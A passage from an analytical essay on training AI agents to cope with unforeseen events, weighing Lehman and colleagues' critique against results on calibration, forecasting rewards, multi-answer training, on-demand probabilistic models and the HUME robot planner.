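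This description of the formalism is fair, but a training method's assumptions don't limit what the trained system can do. Pretraining also assumes that future text will resemble past text, yet the resulting models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. The argument therefore depends on how the training affects agents in practice.

### Can hard training make an agent more fragile?

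An aircraft that carries just enough fuel to reach its destination is slightly cheaper to fly. Spare fuel helps in many kinds of emergency, including some that nobody has listed. If an agent trains in a world without emergencies, spare fuel makes every flight more expensive and never helps, so the agent learns not to carry it. Lehman and colleagues see the same pattern in the mortgage crisis of 2007, when lenders relied on models built on the assumption that risky borrowers wouldn't all default together.

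The paper has no experiment to support these analogies. The hallucination tax that Song and colleagues measured is better evidence. Their models were trained only on problems with answers and learned to rely on there being one, which was not true of the test. Damani and colleagues' results also support this, since training for correctness alone worsened calibration on unfamiliar subjects.

Another possible case is Claude Mythos 5's conclusion that real computer systems were part of an exercise. A model that has practised in many simulations might come to expect them. But it had also been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, so its training may not have been the cause.

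But mixing a few unanswerable problems into the training repaired most of the damage. This supports the usual practice of adding whatever was missing, at least once somebody has noticed it. The models of 2026 also break down much less often in the simulated vending business than those of early 2025, which counts against a general rule that more reinforcement learning makes agents more fragile. It doesn't prove that the training helped, because companies changed many other things in the meantime. Hard training seems to create particular blind spots rather than a fragility that grows with every round.

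### Planning for trouble or letting trouble choose

Lehman and colleagues call the usual approach "anticipate-and-train". Developers collect problems, add any others they can think of, train a single policy on all of them, and release it into a world that keeps changing.

The alternative, "diversify-and-filter", keeps many different solutions in use and drops those that fail on new problems. The company might run twenty planners. One leaves half an hour of slack, another splits the round between two vans, and another phones each customer before setting out. When the film crew arrives, some planners fail. The company drops those and makes varied copies of the ones that worked, without anyone having to anticipate film crews.

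Evolution works like this, and markets and science do too, more loosely. It has no theory of risk and no fixed time limit, and it can change any part of an animal, including how the animal learns. Each species also creates new problems for the others. Lehman and colleagues use the zebra mussel as an example of what evolution produces. It reached the Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s, spread rapidly and clogged water pipes. They contrast it with a self-driving car trained only in the United States, which they would not expect to cope with British roads.

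The mussels are a selected example, since ships carry many species to places where they die and we hear mostly about the ones that thrive. Evolution as a whole has also proved more durable than individual species, which can do well for an age and then vanish. Even the trilobites, a large group of species, died out after more than 200 million years. A system that improves by losing some of its members is of little use to a hospital patient.

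Filtering doesn't avoid the problem of generalisation either. Suppose each of the twenty planners has a 50% chance of surviving any new kind of trouble, purely by luck. About ten will survive the film crew, and about five of those will survive whatever comes next, so the survivors are no better than the planners that failed. Filtering helps only if planners that cope with one surprise are more likely to cope with others. A habit of leaving some slack may help with other surprises, but a habit of always avoiding bridges probably won't.

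Lehman and colleagues suggest bringing the filter into training. Developers could find many solutions to ordinary problems, then discard those that fail on strange test cases written by people or language models. This would keep more variety than the usual method, but people or models would still have to invent the strange cases. To avoid that, the researchers also suggest training competing models on text in the order people wrote it, so that each year's text introduces things that were new at the time. They propose both ideas as research directions and have not tested them.

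### The reply from broad training

Lehman and colleagues argue that generalisation doesn't solve the problem of unforeseen events. They use the case of a program that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap, and is then given an unknown species whose measurements fall among those of the edible ones. If the program only generalises from its examples, it might classify the mushroom as safe, whereas a sensible person would leave it alone because it is unfamiliar.

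One reply is that a language model isn't limited to two measurements. Its training data includes warnings against eating unidentified mushrooms, so it can learn caution towards unfamiliar things as a general rule. With broad enough training, few situations would be new in every respect, and the model could reason about the rest. Lehman and colleagues accept much of this. They say broad data explains why language models are so useful, and that the data probably includes Knight's work. But they doubt that reasoning is enough, because a model can reason carefully and still ignore what it doesn't know.

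Two results since the paper came out in January 2025 support the reply on some points, and neither needed a new formalism. The paper cites the ARC puzzles, which are meant to require skills that a model hasn't practised, as a test that language models had "(until recently)" failed. On ARC-AGI-3, the later set of games without instructions, the best models went from almost complete failure to a good score within six months. AI systems have also caught up with superforecasters on questions about events after their training data ended.

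Other results favour Lehman and colleagues. A rule about unfamiliar mushrooms helps a model only if it notices that a mushroom is unfamiliar. When researchers removed the right option from medical exam questions, leading models still chose a wrong diagnosis on most of them. Confidence training also carried over poorly to unfamiliar subjects, at least in small models.

Part of the disagreement is difficult to test. A critic can say that a model coped with a strange situation because its training text must have covered something similar, or that it failed because the situation was truly new. Lehman and colleagues recognise the related problem of measuring robustness to things that nobody can anticipate. Researchers could freeze a model, wait for an event that nobody anticipated, and compare how the model and experienced people handle it.

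### Rewards from real events

Developers can also train models to forecast real events. In 2025, Turtel and coauthors trained language models on the outcomes of real forecasts, and others have followed. The developer asks the model for probabilities on questions whose answers became known only after its training text ended. A suitable reward is the negative Brier score, because honest probabilities receive the highest reward on average.

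Forecasting meets Karpathy's conditions for this sort of practice even though nobody can rerun the morning. Predicting when the van will arrive doesn't affect its arrival time, so the model can attempt the same question a hundred times and the developer can score every attempt against the one outcome.

This kind of training can teach a model to allow for causes that nobody listed. Suppose a model must predict whether a van will reach customer B by eleven. A burst water main or a film crew could delay the van, even if nobody thought of it beforehand. If vans were late on 15% of mornings, and the causes the model can name explain lateness on only 10%, the model gets more reward for predicting a 15% chance of lateness. It then learns to add five percentage points for causes it can't name.

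But a common step in training would undo this. Suppose the bridge has a 2% chance of being closed, and the model makes two forecasts, 1% and 3%. If the bridge is open, the penalties are 0.0001 and 0.0009, so the lower forecast does better by 0.0008. If it is closed, the higher forecast does better by 0.0392. Without that step, these differences balance over many mornings, because 98% of 0.0008 equals 2% of 0.0392, so the average forecast stays at the correct 2%.

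The usual procedure divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation. He and colleagues removed this step when they trained models to meet confidence targets. With two attempts, the division makes the gap between their rewards the same size whether or not the event happens. The lower forecast gets the higher reward on 98 mornings out of 100, so the training pushes the forecast towards zero. The same would happen for any event with a chance below 50%, so a developer who kept this step would be training the model to underestimate unlikely events.

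Without the division, learning about rare events is still slow. A developer needs about 870 independent mornings before the difference in average Brier score between a forecast of 2% and one of 0.1% reaches twice its standard error, or about 420 with the logarithmic score. News questions from the same few months aren't independent, because one war or banking crisis can decide hundreds of them.

What the model learns about unlisted causes also applies only while surprises remain as frequent as they were in training, and only to outcomes that the training questions covered. If every question is about whether a delivery is late, the model learns nothing about vans that arrive on time with the wrong parcels.

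### Three answers instead of one

A doctor whose patient has a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen may suspect appendicitis but keep a kidney stone in mind. Training that rewards a single correct answer discourages a model from considering alternatives in this way. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to keep several possibilities open by asking for three different answers in a single reply and giving a point for each correct one. A second version, based on RLCR, also asked for a confidence in each answer and subtracted the average squared error of the three confidences from the reward.

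The experiments used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on three sets of tasks: listing plausible diagnoses for patients, answering HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, and solving short programming exercises. The table compares the version without confidences with a model trained in the usual way to give one answer. Both models had to give three answers in one reply.

| Task | Right answers out of three, trained for one | Right answers out of three, trained for three | First answer right, trained for one | First answer right, trained for three |
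|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.67 | 0.79 | 42% | 42% |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | 0.23 | 0.27 | 17% | 19% |
| Programming | 0.95 | 1.35 | 35% | 49% |

Training the model to give three answers therefore did more than asking for three could. But on diagnosis, the new model's first answer was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the single answer from the model trained to give one. A doctor about to order tests may still prefer the longer list, while one who has to treat the patient immediately may want the best single guess.

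The version with confidences is close to a direct test of the catch-all. Each HotpotQA question has one right answer, and Puri and colleagues required the three confidences to add up to no more than 100%, so the remainder is the probability that the answer isn't on the list. The right answer was on the list 27% of the time, so a well-calibrated model would have left an average of 73% unassigned.

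The model left far too little probability for answers outside its list. The calibration error for the whole list was 44 percentage points, so if the model was overconfident throughout, its three confidences added up to about 71% on average, leaving 29% for other answers. Puri and colleagues found that the model strongly tended to make its confidences add up to 100%, even after training. In a medical example from the paper, the model gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%, with nothing for any other disease.

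The model would have earned a higher reward by reserving more confidence for unlisted answers, so the problem is what it learned, not the scoring. Puri and colleagues suggest better exploration during training. A simpler experiment would be to make "something else" a required fourth entry with its own confidence. The current method produces a longer list but reserves far too little confidence for answers not on it. The model was also small, and the questions were unusually hard.

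### A model built for the occasion

Statistical models of the kind psychologists use handle evidence consistently, but each covers only the factors its designer included. A language model can consider almost any factor, though it may weigh the evidence badly. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) combine the two by having a language model write a small statistical model for each new situation.

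Suppose someone describes the results of a canoeing tournament and asks how strong Kay, one of the athletes, is. The language model translates the results and the question into code, adds background knowledge, such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and works out which factors depend on which. It then writes a program that simulates tournaments. The computer runs the program many times, discards every simulated tournament whose results differ from the real ones, and tallies Kay's strength in the rest. If Kay usually wins but lost once, then in most of the remaining tournaments she will be strong and will have had a bad day when she lost.

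The researchers compared the system's judgements with people's in three experiments on invented sports events. In the first, the description explained how strength and effort produce a result. In the second, readers had to supply much of this from their own knowledge. The third added details that nobody had planned for. Twenty people wrote comments that would change their own predictions, such as "the athlete had taken an energy drink" or "the athlete had pulled a shoulder muscle", and twenty others judged nine of these extended stories. The system had to work out how to represent each detail in its program. In one case, it made an energy drink multiply pulling strength by 1.3.

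The system's answers were generally closer to people's than those of the same language model working alone, with or without step-by-step reasoning, and the advantage was greatest in the third experiment. The language model's answers alone tended to change too much after a surprising result. When a fast runner lost once to a slow one, the model sometimes rated the slow runner as faster, despite all the earlier results.

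Wong and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights as the language model. They didn't compare their system with reasoning models, which they expect would do better alone and also write better programs. They measured how closely the system agreed with people, whose judgments can be wrong. The system also couldn't handle an injury that affects only later matches until the researchers gave it an example of how to represent the order of events.

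This method can handle factors its designers never listed, provided that someone mentions them or the language model proposes them before the program is written. After that, the program can't consider anything new. If the code doesn't include leaks, a leaking canoe can't be identified as the cause of a defeat, however many times the program runs. The system automates what McCarthy thought was the hard part of the missionaries puzzle, turning a situation into a formal description, but it still can't account for anything the description leaves out. One remedy would be to write a new program whenever the results look very unlikely under the old one.

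### A robot that checks its guesses

A household robot has to find things out by acting. In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe HUME, a system that translates an instruction into a formal goal, compares the goal with the robot's stored knowledge, and uses a language model to guess whatever is missing. Each guess comes with the conditions for testing it. For example, to test "there may be a plate in the fridge", the robot must be at the fridge with the door open.

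The system marks every guess as true, false or unknown. A conventional planning program then looks for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal with the lowest total penalty. Relying on an unknown guess adds a large penalty, so the program schedules a check of that guess first. If the check fails, the robot records the failure, requests new guesses and plans again.

In one trial, the robot had to bring a zero-sugar drink. It guessed one was in the fridge, picked up a can, looked at it from several sides and found it was the regular kind. It then tried the kitchen island and found the right can. In another demonstration, a robot assumed that a microwave button added ten seconds, saw the display rise by five, and corrected its plan.

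Xiao and colleagues compared this approach with planners that made no guesses and planners that treated their guesses as facts. In a simulated world of blocks and unlabelled machines, the planners that made no guesses consistently failed. Treating guesses as uncertain worked better than treating them as facts, both there and in a real home. The home trials covered only five tasks, with three attempts at each. The researchers also repeated failed grasps and put back dropped objects, so the results concern planning rather than the robot's overall reliability.

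The system is a simple form of the metacognition that Johnson and colleagues recommend, because it records what information the robot lacks. It also includes checks in the plan, so the robot makes them even when it has detected no sign of a problem. Such checks would have helped the vending agents that proceeded without confirming that their goods had arrived.

But HUME fills only the gaps that the instruction reveals. Xiao and colleagues assume that the instruction names every missing concept, so a robot sent for a zero-sugar drink would check the sugar content, but nothing would prompt it to check whether the drink had expired. They also assume that the task is possible and don't let the language model give up, so a robot in a house without zero-sugar drinks would keep searching until it reached its limit on attempts. They hope later versions will learn from failures which concepts were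 missing, which would let the robot add them to its list.
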